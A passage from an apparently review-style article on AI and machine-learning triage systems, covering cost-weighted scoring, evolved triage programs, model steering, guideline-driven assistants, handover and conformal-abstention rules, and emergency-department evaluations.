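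A developer can also leave the language model alone and optimise the program around it. Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, started with a set of simple triage programs, each of which prompts a model and processes its answers. A language model then rewrote the programs over hundreds of generations, and the best-scoring ones survived. The score was

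0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × emergency recall,

where recall is another name for sensitivity. The bonus for recall was meant to reflect the higher cost of under-triage, but the cost ratio it implies depends on the test set. With N patients and a share s of emergencies, a missed emergency lowers accuracy by 1/N and recall by 1/(sN), while a needless referral only lowers accuracy by 1/N. The implied ratio is therefore

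(0.85 + 0.15/s) / 0.85 = 1 + 0.176/s.

| Share of emergencies | Implied cost ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 33% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 18.6 |

The programs evolved on 45 written cases, a third of them emergencies. With that mix and a weight of 0.15 on recall, the score penalized a missed emergency only 1.5 times as much as a needless referral. A ratio of 10 to 1 on the same cases would have needed a recall weight of 0.75.

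The best program nevertheless raised emergency recall from 60% to 97% and accuracy from 77.3% to 87.1%. Correct answers fell from 88% to 83% among patients who needed a non-urgent appointment, and over-triage rose from 16% to 19% among those who could look after themselves. The program therefore catches between five and six more of the 15 emergencies and makes about one extra mistake on the other cases, so it beats the starting program at any sensible weighting of under-triage against over-triage.

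But the program evolved on those cases. On 48 cases written by another team, it still caught every emergency, while its accuracy dropped to 75.1% because the caution that helped with heart attacks also led it to send too many patients with mild illness to emergency care. A developer who tested it only on the new emergencies would have missed these errors.

Optimisation can also produce a system that refers everyone. Sviridov and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting programs with less than 50% accuracy. A program that refers everyone fails this test when a third of the cases are emergencies, because it gets only 33% right, but it would pass if 60% were emergencies. The rule does not guard against a program that refers nobody, which easily passes when emergencies are rare.

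A second experiment used hospital records, with separate cases for training, selection and testing, and gave partial credit for answers one level too urgent. On the 2,000 test cases, the best program under-triaged 21.6% and over-triaged 16.4%, compared with 29.2% and 16.7% for the highest-scoring hand-written program. The best program therefore reduced under-triage without increasing over-triage, but some of the patient descriptions came from discharge notes and may have contained facts that nobody knew at triage.

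Another evolved program was more cautious, with 15.8% under-triage and 30.7% over-triage. When Sviridov and colleagues gave it cases from outside the hospital, it classified every patient as an emergency. One of its rules treated a missing blood pressure as zero.

### Changing the model from inside

Small language models seem to hold more information about urgency than their answers reflect. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to use this information by altering two models' internal numbers as the models wrote their answers. Of the 400 test cases, 144 contained a hazard such as anaphylaxis or a dangerous drug combination. Before these changes, Steerling-8B caught 35% of the hazards with a false-alarm rate of 30%, and Qwen 2.5 7B caught 45% with a false-alarm rate of 16%. For each of four methods, the table shows the reported version that fixed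 the most missed hazards.

| Method | Model | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing named medical concepts | Steerling-8B | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Strengthening hazard-related features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a "truthfulness" direction | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

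Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. Its listed result came from setting the hazard concepts near the top of the range seen in hazards it had caught. Turning those concepts off, which makes no sense as a correction, did about as well (17 fixed and 25 broken), and so did turning off random concepts (26 fixed and 29 broken). Nearly all the concepts were already close to zero, so there was little to adjust.

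For the second method, the team found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards and strengthened the top 20. This changed no answers, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suspect that later layers of the model compensated for the change. The features may also have been poor, since the team had only these 400 cases to find them with.

The last two methods each compute the average difference between the model's internal activations for hazards it caught and hazards it missed, then add that difference to the activations while the model answers. At normal strength, each method caused as many new misses as it corrected. At high strength both did better, and the truthfulness direction raised Qwen's sensitivity from 45% to about 56%. The results don't include how many of the 256 harmless cases became false alarms, so this partial success could come entirely from a lower threshold for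 flagging hazards.

The gap these methods were meant to close, between the hazards detectable in Qwen's internal activations and those its answers flag, is probably smaller than it looks. Basu and colleagues report that a simple classifier could use the activations to separate hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. However, a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patients' messages. A classifier that could only tell the physician's cases from the patients' messages would score about 0.83. The keyword search that graded Qwen's answers was also too strict, and a better one put the model's original sensitivity at 73%.

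Basu and colleagues suggest trying training next, since it can change how the model turns its information into an answer. They also suggest using the classifier as a separate alarm. Developers could then go back to applying a cost ratio by setting a threshold on a score, which is much simpler than steering.

### Following written rules

Telephone nurses work from guidelines in which experts have decided how cautious to be. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a system in which a language model (GPT-5.2) applies those guidelines instead of judging urgency itself. The model reads the notes of a call, picks one of 314 guidelines, such as one for vomiting, and answers its yes-or-no questions. Each question belongs to an urgency level, from "call an ambulance" down to home care. A fixed rule then assigns the call the most urgent level with a "yes" answer.

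On 566 invented calls, GPT-5.2 on its own under-triaged 10% and over-triaged 44%. With ALLMTS, the rates were 4% and 2%. When the model only read the right guideline and chose a level, the rates were 5% and 4%, so most of the improvement came from having that guideline.

The test strongly favours the system, as Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge. The guidelines' publisher wrote the calls and designed each one to test a particular question in a particular guideline. On two older sets of cases from other sources, the system's accuracy was 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those cases gave too little information to decide without asking the caller more, and in one set the system gave no answer in more than half of the errors.

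ALLMTS has a cost ratio, but it is spread across thousands of decisions about which questions to ask and at what level. The rule that a single "yes" outweighs any number of "no" answers is cautious, but it can let false alarms accumulate. If a guideline has 20 questions at its emergency levels and the model wrongly answers "yes" to each of them 1% of the time, independently, the system sends about 18% of mild callers to hospital. Another rule makes under-triage more likely by treating anything the notes don't mention as absent, so a caller whom nobody asked about chest pain is assumed to have none. A service that wants more caution can change these rules and see which callers are affected, which is much harder with a fine-tuned model.

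### When training beats moving a threshold

Before training a model, a developer should check whether changing its decision threshold would be enough. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked patients by their risk of deterioration slightly better than XGBoost, a conventional model, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.65. But it caught only 13.9% of deteriorations, compared with 41.7% for XGBoost. GPT-5.6 Sol raised very few false alarms, so there was plenty of room to lower its threshold, which would cost less than training it to be more cautious.

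Training is worth the effort when it adds information. Fine-tuning on a hospital's records and giving the model the right guideline each reduced both under-triage and over-triage, at least on cases like the ones the developers had in mind. The penalties in CRS-Triage only traded one error for the other, which adjusting a decision threshold can do without more training.

Training also helps when a model misses one kind of patient, as the psychiatric chatbots did with people who could no longer look after themselves. Examples of such patients, alongside similar but milder cases, could teach the model to tell the two apart without lowering the threshold for everyone. The milder cases matter because a model trained to be more cautious with some patients easily becomes more cautious with others. A chatbot that answers in free text may have no threshold to adjust, in which case only training or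 a prompt can change its advice.

The main drawback of training costs into a model is that it fixes the cost ratio. A hospital that uses a threshold can change it the same evening if its ratio falls from 20 to 13 because its beds are full. With a weighted classifier, it can still convert the outputs back into probabilities and apply a new cut-off, but there is no formula for doing this with a fine-tuned chatbot. The chatbot's developer would have to train several versions or accept the same level of caution in a city clinic and a village a day's journey from the nearest hospital. Where the product allows it, it is therefore better to follow Elkan's order and train the model to estimate risks accurately before applying the costs.

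## How should a model express doubt, ask questions or hand over?

A system that relies on a threshold has to make a decision about every patient, even one whose description is too vague or unusual for a reliable estimate of risk. It can instead ask another question or hand the case to a clinician. Both take time, so the system needs a way to tell which cases justify the extra time.

### Does confidence warn of a missed emergency?

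In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health stated almost the same confidence when it was wrong as when it was right, so its stated confidence was a poor signal of error. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) looked separately at the most dangerous errors, using 4,041 triage conversations built from the records of real emergency visits. One language model played the clinician and was given the patient's age, vital signs and earlier diagnoses. Another played the patient and was given the main complaint, the pain score and the home medicines, which the clinician had to ask about. A program traced each disclosed fact back to the hospital record.

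In one experiment, 11 models read the same finished conversations and gave a score to each of the five ESI levels. Measured against the recorded levels, they under-triaged between 33.7% and 62.1% of patients, with GPT-5.6 at 37.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 41.3%. (Nearly half the patients in the collection were in levels 1 and 2, far more than in an ordinary department, which leaves more room for under-triage.)

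Zhu and colleagues called a miss severe if a model put a level 1 or 2 patient in level 4 or 5, and they used the model's highest score as its confidence. Most models with enough severe misses to compare were about as confident in those misses as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their severe misses.

That is encouraging for the two strongest models, but it doesn't show that a hospital could catch their misses this way. The comparison uses averages, so we can't tell how many correct answers a confidence cut-off would also flag. It also mixes triage levels. Every severe miss is an answer of 4 or 5, while most of the patients belonged in levels 1 to 3. A nurse who sees "level 4" needs to know whether confidence is lower when that answer is wrong than when it is right.

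For this purpose, a service should look at the total probability of levels 1 and 2 rather than the model's confidence in its chosen level. Suppose a model gives one patient 50% for level 4 and 50% for level 5, and another 50% for level 4, 25% for level 3 and 25% for level 2. Its confidence is 50% both times, but only the second patient has a real chance of being an emergency.

A model can do better if it is trained to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Qiang and colleagues gave CRS-Triage a confidence score that depends on how complete the record is, whether the measurements and the written complaint point to the same triage level, and how far apart the two most likely levels are. When the model handed over the least confident fifth of patients in MIMIC-IV-ED, under-triage was 4.7% among the rest, compared with 9.6% among all patients. So of the 96 under-triage errors per 1,000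 patients, about 58 were among the 200 handed over. Handing over the patients with the highest expected penalty did almost as well, at 5.1%, so a service whose model gives reasonably accurate probabilities may not need a special confidence score.

Disagreement between two models is another possible trigger. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* found that agreement was fairly reliable when both models advised self-care but not when both advised an urgent review. It recommends that people check every urgent or emergency label anyway. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that six models reading triage conversations agreed with each other more than with the correct level, so a second model would often have confirmed the first one's error.

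### When to hand a case over

Suppose a clinician's review costs d, in the same units as the two errors, and the clinician always decides correctly. For a patient with probability p of an emergency, a review costs less than staying at home (p × C_FN) when p is above d / C_FN, and less than referral, (1 − p) × C_FP, when p is below 1 − d / C_FP. The system should therefore hand the case over when

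d / C_FN < p < 1 − d / C_FP.

With a cost of 10 for a missed emergency, 1 for a needless referral and 0.2 for a review, this band runs from 2% to 80%. If both errors cost 1, it runs from 20% to 80%. Making a missed emergency ten times as bad lowers only the bottom of the band, so the clinician sees many people who are probably well.

C. K. Chow worked out the rule for equal error costs in 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same 20% to 80% band as its example. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the version for unequal costs and the point at which the band disappears. Review never lowers the expected cost if its cost d is above C_FN × C_FP / (C_FN + C_FP), which is 0.91 here. That is the expected cost of deciding without help for a patient at the 1/11 threshold,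 where that cost is highest.

The table shows an invented service with 1,000 callers, 50 of whom have an emergency.

| Risk | Callers | Emergencies | Without reviewers | With reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 | Stay at home | Stay at home |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | Stay at home | Review |
| 30% | 80 | 24 | Refer | Review |
| 85% | 20 | 17 | Refer | Refer |

Without reviewers, the service misses 9 emergencies and makes 59 needless referrals, at a total cost of 149. If it hands 18% of callers to reviewers, it misses 4 emergencies and makes 3 needless referrals. The 180 reviews add 36 to the cost, but the total still falls by almost half, to 79.

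All of this depends on accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is only optimal if the probabilities are exactly right, which never happens in practice. At the bottom of the band, a model that estimates a 1% risk when the true risk is 4% sends home someone a clinician should have seen. As with a single threshold, a service can choose both cut-offs using local cases whose correct answers it knows.

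### Reviewers who make mistakes or have no time

Suppose, more realistically, that reviewers make errors too, catching 80% of emergencies and referring 10% of everyone else. Each review costs 0.2, each missed emergency 10 and each needless referral 1, so the average cost is 0.3 + 1.9p, where p is the caller's risk of an emergency. The band of risks for which review is the best option shrinks to between 3.7% and 24%. In the table, callers with a 5% risk should still get a review, but those with a 30% risk should go straight to hospital, because the reviewer would wrongly keep too many of them at home.

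Under this rule, the total cost is 138.5, so nearly all the benefit of having reviewers is gone. If the service kept handing over both groups, the cost would be about 152, slightly higher than with no reviewers. With the error rates Sax and colleagues measured for nurses in 2023, the band would run only from about 5% to 15%.

These figures assume that reviewers ignore the model's estimate and make errors at the same rate in every group. A clinician who knew that the model's estimate for a caller was 30% would probably be more cautious, but handed-over cases are also harder than average. Studies that treat the reviewer as always right, such as *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, therefore give an upper limit on what human review could achieve.

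When reviewers are busy, the service can raise d until the queue is short enough. At d = 0.6, the band for perfect reviewers runs from 6% to 40%, so only the 80 callers with a 30% risk go to review. Waiting for a review also does more harm to someone who really has an emergency. If a review takes hours, patients at substantial risk should go to hospital first.

Machine learning researchers call the broader problem learning to defer. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Madras and colleagues, who objected in 2018 that Chow's approach depends only on the model's confidence and not on how well the human would do. Madras and colleagues trained the model and the handover rule together, taking human error into account. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed that this training method could produce the wrong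 rule, and proposed a better one.

Alves and colleagues add unequal costs and limits on each reviewer's workload. Their system estimates how likely each reviewer is to get each case right, then assigns the whole batch of cases to minimise the total cost. It cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, but the test used fraud alerts and nine simulated analysts, so it's weak evidence about nurses. They also warn against training the model and the handover rule together. A model trained that way does worst on the cases it would hand over, which is a problem when the reviewers are off duty and can't take them.

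A general chatbot usually has no clinician to hand over to. If it tells a user to "ask a doctor" about possible meningitis, it is in effect directing them to slower care. When it hands over, it needs to tell the user specifically where to go, by when, and what they can safely do in the meantime.

### Recognising an unfamiliar patient

A model can be confident about a patient unlike anyone in its training data. Conformal prediction can detect such cases, as well as those where the evidence fits more than one answer. The developer usually sets aside records of past patients whose outcomes are known. For a new patient, "emergency" stays on the list of possible answers unless the risk score is lower than about 90% of the past emergencies' scores, and "not an emergency" stays on unless the score is higher than about 90% of the past non-emergencies' scores. The system acts if one answer remains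 and hands over if both do. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) uses this rule to predict premature births.

The method guarantees that, if new patients resemble past ones, "emergency" will wrongly drop off the list for at most about 10% of future emergencies. Triage needs a separate cut-off for each kind of patient, because a system that refers nobody could still meet a guarantee of being right for 90% of all patients. Guaranteeing that at most 5% of emergencies are missed requires at least 19 past emergencies, and a useful cut-off requires many more.

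*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) applies a similar guarantee to intensive care alarms. Its three-way rule silenced 1.5% of genuine alarms, under its limit of 5%. The statistical correction grows with the number of candidate rules, and the first attempt could certify a rule in only 1 of 15 splits of the development data. Choosing the candidates beforehand on separate data raised that to 8. The guarantee limits one kind of error but does not account for the harm from the other, so a service still has to check how many patients the rule hands over.

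*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and uses conformal prediction to decide when to withhold a score. Each hour, COMPOSER compares the patient's data with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the patient looks stranger than about 95% of the examples in each set, it labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score. The usual conformal method hands over when both answers fit, but COMPOSER declines to answer when neither fits, so a patient with familiar data and a 50% risk still gets a score.

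In emergency departments at UC San Diego and Emory, COMPOSER abstained from scoring 14% to 16% of the hours without sepsis and 7% to 10% of the hours with sepsis. In the median group, it abstained for every relevant hour in only 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

At the second hospital system, COMPOSER raised 78% to 86% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network. That figure is hard to accept because in intensive care there, the two models' alarms were correct about equally often (24.3% and 23.0%). This could hardly be true if the simpler network raised seven times as many false alarms while finding a similar number of cases. COMPOSER also handled old measurements differently, so the improvement can't all be credited to conformal prediction.

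Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate case. The hospital's alert appears only when a score is above the threshold, so a patient without a score gets no alert, just like a patient at low risk. A triage system that used "I don't know" in this way would under-triage some patients without staff knowing.

### COMPOSER in use

UC San Diego switched on the COMPOSER sepsis alerts in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before that date with 1,152 in the following five months. With the alerts on, in-hospital mortality was 9.5%, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without them. The share of patients who received all the recommended early treatments was 53.4%, compared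 with a predicted 48.4%.

The mortality result depends heavily on that prediction. Actual mortality before the alerts was 10.3%, so the raw fall was 0.8 percentage points, and the rest of the 1.9-point benefit comes from the model's prediction that deaths would have risen. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The study didn't randomise patients or examine harm to people without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. It also tested the whole alert system, so it can't show whether the "I don't know" label helped.

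A later version of COMPOSER passes uncertain cases to a second system before alerting a nurse. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), these are cases with scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a range that includes the old alert threshold of 0.6. A language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. The system then sends an alert only if sepsis is among the five most likely diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alert immediately.

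On 754 new emergency visits, both versions caught 70.8% of sepsis cases, but the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, which means discrimination improved. The notes contained information missing from the score, and the system looked for it only when it was likely to affect the decision.

### When is a question worth asking?

By the same reasoning, a chatbot's question is worth the delay only if an answer could change the decision. Suppose a caller has a 6% risk of an emergency, below the 1/11 threshold for referral, so the chatbot would advise them to stay at home. It could ask a question to which 60% of people with an emergency and 10% of other people would answer yes. A yes would raise this caller's risk to 28%, so the chatbot would refer them, while a no would lower it to 2.8% and leave the advice unchanged.

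If the model keeps the caller at home without asking the question, the expected loss is 0.6. Asking lowers the average loss to 0.33, so the question is worth asking if the loss from the delay is less than about 0.27, roughly a quarter of the loss from a needless referral.

If a caller's risk is 0.5%, answering yes to this question still leaves it below 3%. If the risk is 60%, answering no only lowers it to 40%. The answer doesn't change the advice for either caller. It can change the advice only when the risk before the question is asked is between about 1.6% and 18%. The model should tell a caller with a 60% risk to call an ambulance first, and ask questions afterwards.

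A question that is useless alone can still be worth asking with others, since two yes answers may move a patient across the threshold when one would not. A short fixed check for danger signs can therefore make sense even for callers who seem well.

### Do models ask well and use the answers?

The earlier benchmark MediQ (Li and colleagues, 2024) made 12,863 medical exam questions and clinical cases interactive. According to Zhu and colleagues, it examined how models choose follow-up questions and how seeking information relates to diagnostic performance. It tested diagnosis, which usually takes more questions than deciding how urgently someone needs care.

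In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues had the 11 models interview the same simulated patients for up to ten rounds. After six rounds, every model had collected between 52.7% and 53.9% of the available facts. The range is narrow for models of such different sizes, and it may reflect the simulated patient more than the models' skill at asking questions. After ten rounds, the range was 58.1% to 68.0%. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, collected the most facts but had the highest under-triage rate, 62.1%, when reading finished conversations, which suggests that collecting information and using it are different skills.

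The measure also rewards a model for asking many questions rather than useful ones. Patients had on average more than seven facts about home medicines, so a model could raise its score by asking about every medicine. By the rule above, most of those questions are probably not worth the delay. A better measure would count how often an answer moved a patient across the threshold and how many questions that took.

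Srirag and colleagues tested only whether models use the answers. They showed six models increasingly long portions of 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations and 50 that clinicians had written. Seeing more than the first four turns, which covered the main complaint, did not reliably improve accuracy. Removing the opening changed accuracy, but removing later passages hardly affected it.

The models then chose when to commit to a triage level. Most committed after a quarter or half of the remaining conversation, while three clinicians tended to wait longer. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians' agreement with the recorded level was at least 0.887, on a scale where 1 is perfect and larger errors lower the score more. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.215.

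Telling these models to wait longer before answering probably wouldn't have helped, because their answers didn't improve as they saw more of the conversation. They could find the relevant facts, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 together identified more danger signs in the sickest patients than in the mildest. But in the four open models, the probability of the correct triage level fell as the conversation went on.

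The later turns do contain useful information. When Zhu and colleagues gave a simple statistical model the facts from their study's conversations round by round, its accuracy rose to 59%, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common level. One remedy is to have the language model ask questions and extract facts, and have a conventional model estimate the risk. COMPOSER's later version divides the work similarly.

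### How should the advice be worded?

Once a system has decided what a patient should do, it can tell them using a percentage, a hedge ("this could be serious"), conditional advice ("go now if the pain spreads") or a firm instruction with warning signs. There is little evidence on how readers respond to these wordings, and most of it is indirect. None of the studies here compares all four on the same patients.

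When a model states a risk as a percentage, the reader has to decide whether it is high enough to seek care. In the chest pain trial by Hess and colleagues, patients who saw and discussed their own risk chose less testing than patients who received usual care. That is appropriate when the risk is low and a doctor explains it, but "12%" may falsely reassure a person alone at home.

A hedged answer can leave even professionals unsure what it advises. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a clinician read 16 free-text triage answers without seeing the correct triage level. Two judge models classified one answer to an emergency as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. The clinician thought it made no definite recommendation and should have made an urgent one. This is one clinician's reading of one answer, but a patient is unlikely to find such an answer clearer.

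Conditional advice leaves part of the triage to the patient. If the condition is something the patient already knows, such as whether the pain has spread to an arm, the chatbot should usually ask about it and then decide. Conditions make more sense for things that haven't happened yet or that the patient can measure at home. In the repeat of the Mount Sinai test, strict scoring counted conditional advice as a miss, and nobody checked whether patients would follow it. In the benchmark by Linzmayer and colleagues, models also under-triaged more with free-text answers in general than with multiple-choice answers.

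The nearest evidence on firm messages comes from nurses' responses to the COMPOSER alert, which warned that a patient was at risk of severe sepsis, listed the main reasons and prompted the nurse to choose a response. Nurses chose "will notify MD immediately" for more than half of the alerts and closed only 5.9% without responding. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses chose to notify a doctor, though nurses may have chosen this for the patients who looked sickest. The wording of a handover may also matter. Shashikumar and colleagues (2021) cite a study in which telling users that a case was unusual helped them spot and correct a model's errors.

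A model can give a firm instruction and still express doubt. If the risk of a serious condition is 12%, it can say, "Go to the emergency department now. This will probably turn out not to be serious, but you need an examination to be sure." This puts the action first and states the risk honestly. Someone who can stay at home needs equally clear advice about which changes mean they should go, and how soon.

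The explanation can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues also asked each model for a short closing message to the patient, and used an automatic checker to compare the message's medical claims with the conversation. GPT-5.6 did best, but the conversation supported only 66% of its claims, and its messages included 56% of the key facts. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 44% and 39%. If a message gives the right instruction but cites a symptom the patient never mentioned, the patient has a good reason to ignore it.

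## What have evaluations in emergency departments and dispatch centres found?

Unlike a written case, a real patient doesn't come with an answer that somebody chose beforehand. If a nurse lets someone wait and they go home well, nobody can tell whether waiting was safe or the patient was lucky. Evaluations in live care therefore score triage against a stand-in for urgency, such as a later death or an expert's opinion, and every stand-in mislabels some patients. Of the studies below, the one with the most dramatic result is the least believable. The two randomised trials found small effects or none.

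### What can stand in for the true urgency?

| Stand-in | An emergency it can overlook | A non-emergency it can count as an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert review of the notes | One whose key symptom nobody wrote down | A mild-looking case that seems obvious once the reviewer knows how it ended |
| Intensive care | A severe allergic reaction that staff treat within minutes | A stable patient who has a complication days later |
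| Hospital admission | The same allergic reaction, if the patient goes home that evening | A frail person with nobody at home to help |
| Death | Almost any emergency, since most patients survive | A dying patient for whom speed makes no difference |
| Resources used | A low blood sugar that one injection corrects | A well patient whose doctor orders several tests |
| First vital signs | A stroke with a normal pulse and blood pressure | Someone whose lung disease always keeps their oxygen low |

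The study scores a wait as correct for patients in the middle column, which makes under-triage look rarer than it is. It also counts waits by patients in the last column as under-triage, although those waits did no harm.

Good treatment causes the worst distortion in studies that judge triage by what later happens to patients. Suppose 100 people with the same severe asthma attack arrive at each of two hospitals. The first hospital treats them all at once, and 5 end up in intensive care. The second leaves them in the waiting room, and 20 do. A study that uses intensive care as its standard would find 95 over-triaged patients at the first hospital and 20 under-triaged patients at the second. If each under-triaged patient counts as much as four over-triaged ones, the second hospital gets the lower error score (80 against 95), although it under-triaged all 100 of its patients and the first hospital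 triaged all of its patients correctly.

A model trained on the first hospital's records would score asthma attacks like these as low-risk. If nurses followed its scores, they might withhold the prompt treatment that had kept the risk low.

Counting urgent treatments as well as outcomes helps, and Sax and colleagues did this when they measured nurses' errors. But treatment depends partly on the triage level. A doctor may order more tests for a patient labelled level 2 than for the same patient labelled level 4, and the extra care can then make the label look correct. Expert reviewers avoid this problem if they see only what the nurse saw, but they often disagree with each other and can't read 100,000 records.

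### Comparisons that left care unchanged

Many evaluations record a system's answer without letting it influence care, so its mistakes can't hurt anyone. In a 2025 study summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, Nover and colleagues trained a model on 1.8 million past emergency visits. They then compared its predictions of hospital admission with nurses' for 46,912 new visits. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted, with a false-alarm rate of 14.3%. The model identified 70.8%, and its overall accuracy of 85.4% implies a false-alarm rate of about 11%.

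The model made fewer errors of both kinds than the nurses, and adding their predictions to the model's was no better than using the model alone. But both were predicting admission, which hospitals need to do when they plan beds. The result is much weaker evidence about who can safely wait.

*Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six earlier evaluations, only two of which have usable error rates. In a German emergency department, 378 patients used the symptom checker Ada. Compared with the nurses' triage, the app under-triaged 8.9% of them, and its advice was potentially hazardous for 5.3%. In a Chinese emergency department, a machine learning system had a mistriage rate of 0.9%, compared with 1.2% for the usual method, but these rates don't separate under-triage from over-triage.

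According to the review's abstract, machine learning "reduced mis-triage rates by 0.3-8.9%". The 0.3 is the difference between the two Chinese rates. The 8.9 appears to be Ada's under-triage rate, misreported as a reduction.

### Checking only the disagreements

*Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) limited expert review to the cases on which two raters disagreed, which takes less work than reviewing every case. Physicians at King Saud Medical City in Riyadh triaged 138 patients (139 in the paper's tables) on the five-level Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, where level 1 is the most urgent. A research assistant recorded each patient's details, and the team gave ChatGPT (GPT-4) a short summary and asked for a level.

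ChatGPT and the physicians agreed on 85.6% of the patients. When they disagreed, a senior consultant judged the case without seeing either answer. The consultant's ratings cover 21 patients:

| Rater | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The paper reports ChatGPT's accuracy as 42.86%, because it agreed with the consultant in 9 of the 21 cases reviewed. The consultant reviewed only cases where ChatGPT and the physicians disagreed, so this figure doesn't measure ChatGPT's accuracy across the department, and the review couldn't detect an emergency that both had missed. If the consultant had endorsed every rating that ChatGPT and the physicians shared, ChatGPT's overall accuracy would be 91%. But the consultant thought the physicians' ratings were too urgent in a third of the reviewed cases, so some of the shared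 ratings were probably too urgent as well.

This design can still show which of two raters is better, since the cases they agree on count equally for both. The physicians did better than ChatGPT, making as many over-triage errors and fewer under-triage errors. In Alomari and colleagues' table, ChatGPT rated four patients as level 1 whom the consultant put in level 2, and rated five patients as less urgent than the consultant did. The table therefore doesn't support their emphasis on ChatGPT's tendency to overestimate urgency, which they suggest may be the safer way to err.

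These results are not firm because they come from only 21 patients. The table also lists 22 correct answers for the 21 cases. If the two raters had disagreed on every case, at most one could have been right on each, so the sample must include at least one case on which they agreed.

### Nurses with a recommended level

Taylor and colleagues tested a tool that nurses used in three emergency departments of one American health system. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool works and reuses the study's data to estimate its financial effect.

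When a patient arrives, the nurse records their age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and existing illnesses. From these, the tool estimates the probabilities of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. If the probability of critical care or surgery is above a set threshold, the tool recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation, and can choose a different level.

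The study compared visits in the 180 days before and after each department introduced the tool, 174,648 in total. The share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The remaining share, in levels 1 and 2, fell from 27.3% to 24.9%.

The main change was towards less urgent levels. This would reduce over-triage if the tool was right about those patients and increase under-triage if it was wrong, and the totals can't show which happened. But the number of patients in levels 1 and 2 hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after), so most of the movement was probably from level 3 to level 4. The Emergency Severity Index separates those two levels largely by expected workload. The shift mattered for efficiency because patients in levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area that doesn't use a bed.

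Some of the shift may have had causes other than the tool. The departments had 7,840 more visits in the second period. If all of the extra visits were for minor problems, they would account for nearly two thirds of the increase in levels 4 and 5.

The typical visit became 19 minutes shorter, and the team attributes 15.6 of those minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. The study is a before-and-after comparison, like the main study of the COMPOSER sepsis alerts. It compares different seasons, and the departments introduced the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still changing who came to hospital.

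Levin and colleagues estimate that the faster visits added $12.6 million to the hospitals' operating margin if most costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if costs rise with each visit. Several of the researchers work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer. Their model includes revenue, staff and supplies but no cost for a missed emergency, so a hospital that used it alone to choose thresholds would give no weight to the harm from under-triage.

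### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Cardiac arrest avoids much of the measurement problem, because a registry can confirm afterwards whether the patient's heart had stopped. Recognising an arrest over the phone is difficult, but it lets the dispatcher tell the caller to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that analysed the audio of emergency calls in Copenhagen and updated its estimate every second. The table compares it with the dispatchers on 169,049 calls, 1,110 of them about a confirmed cardiac arrest.

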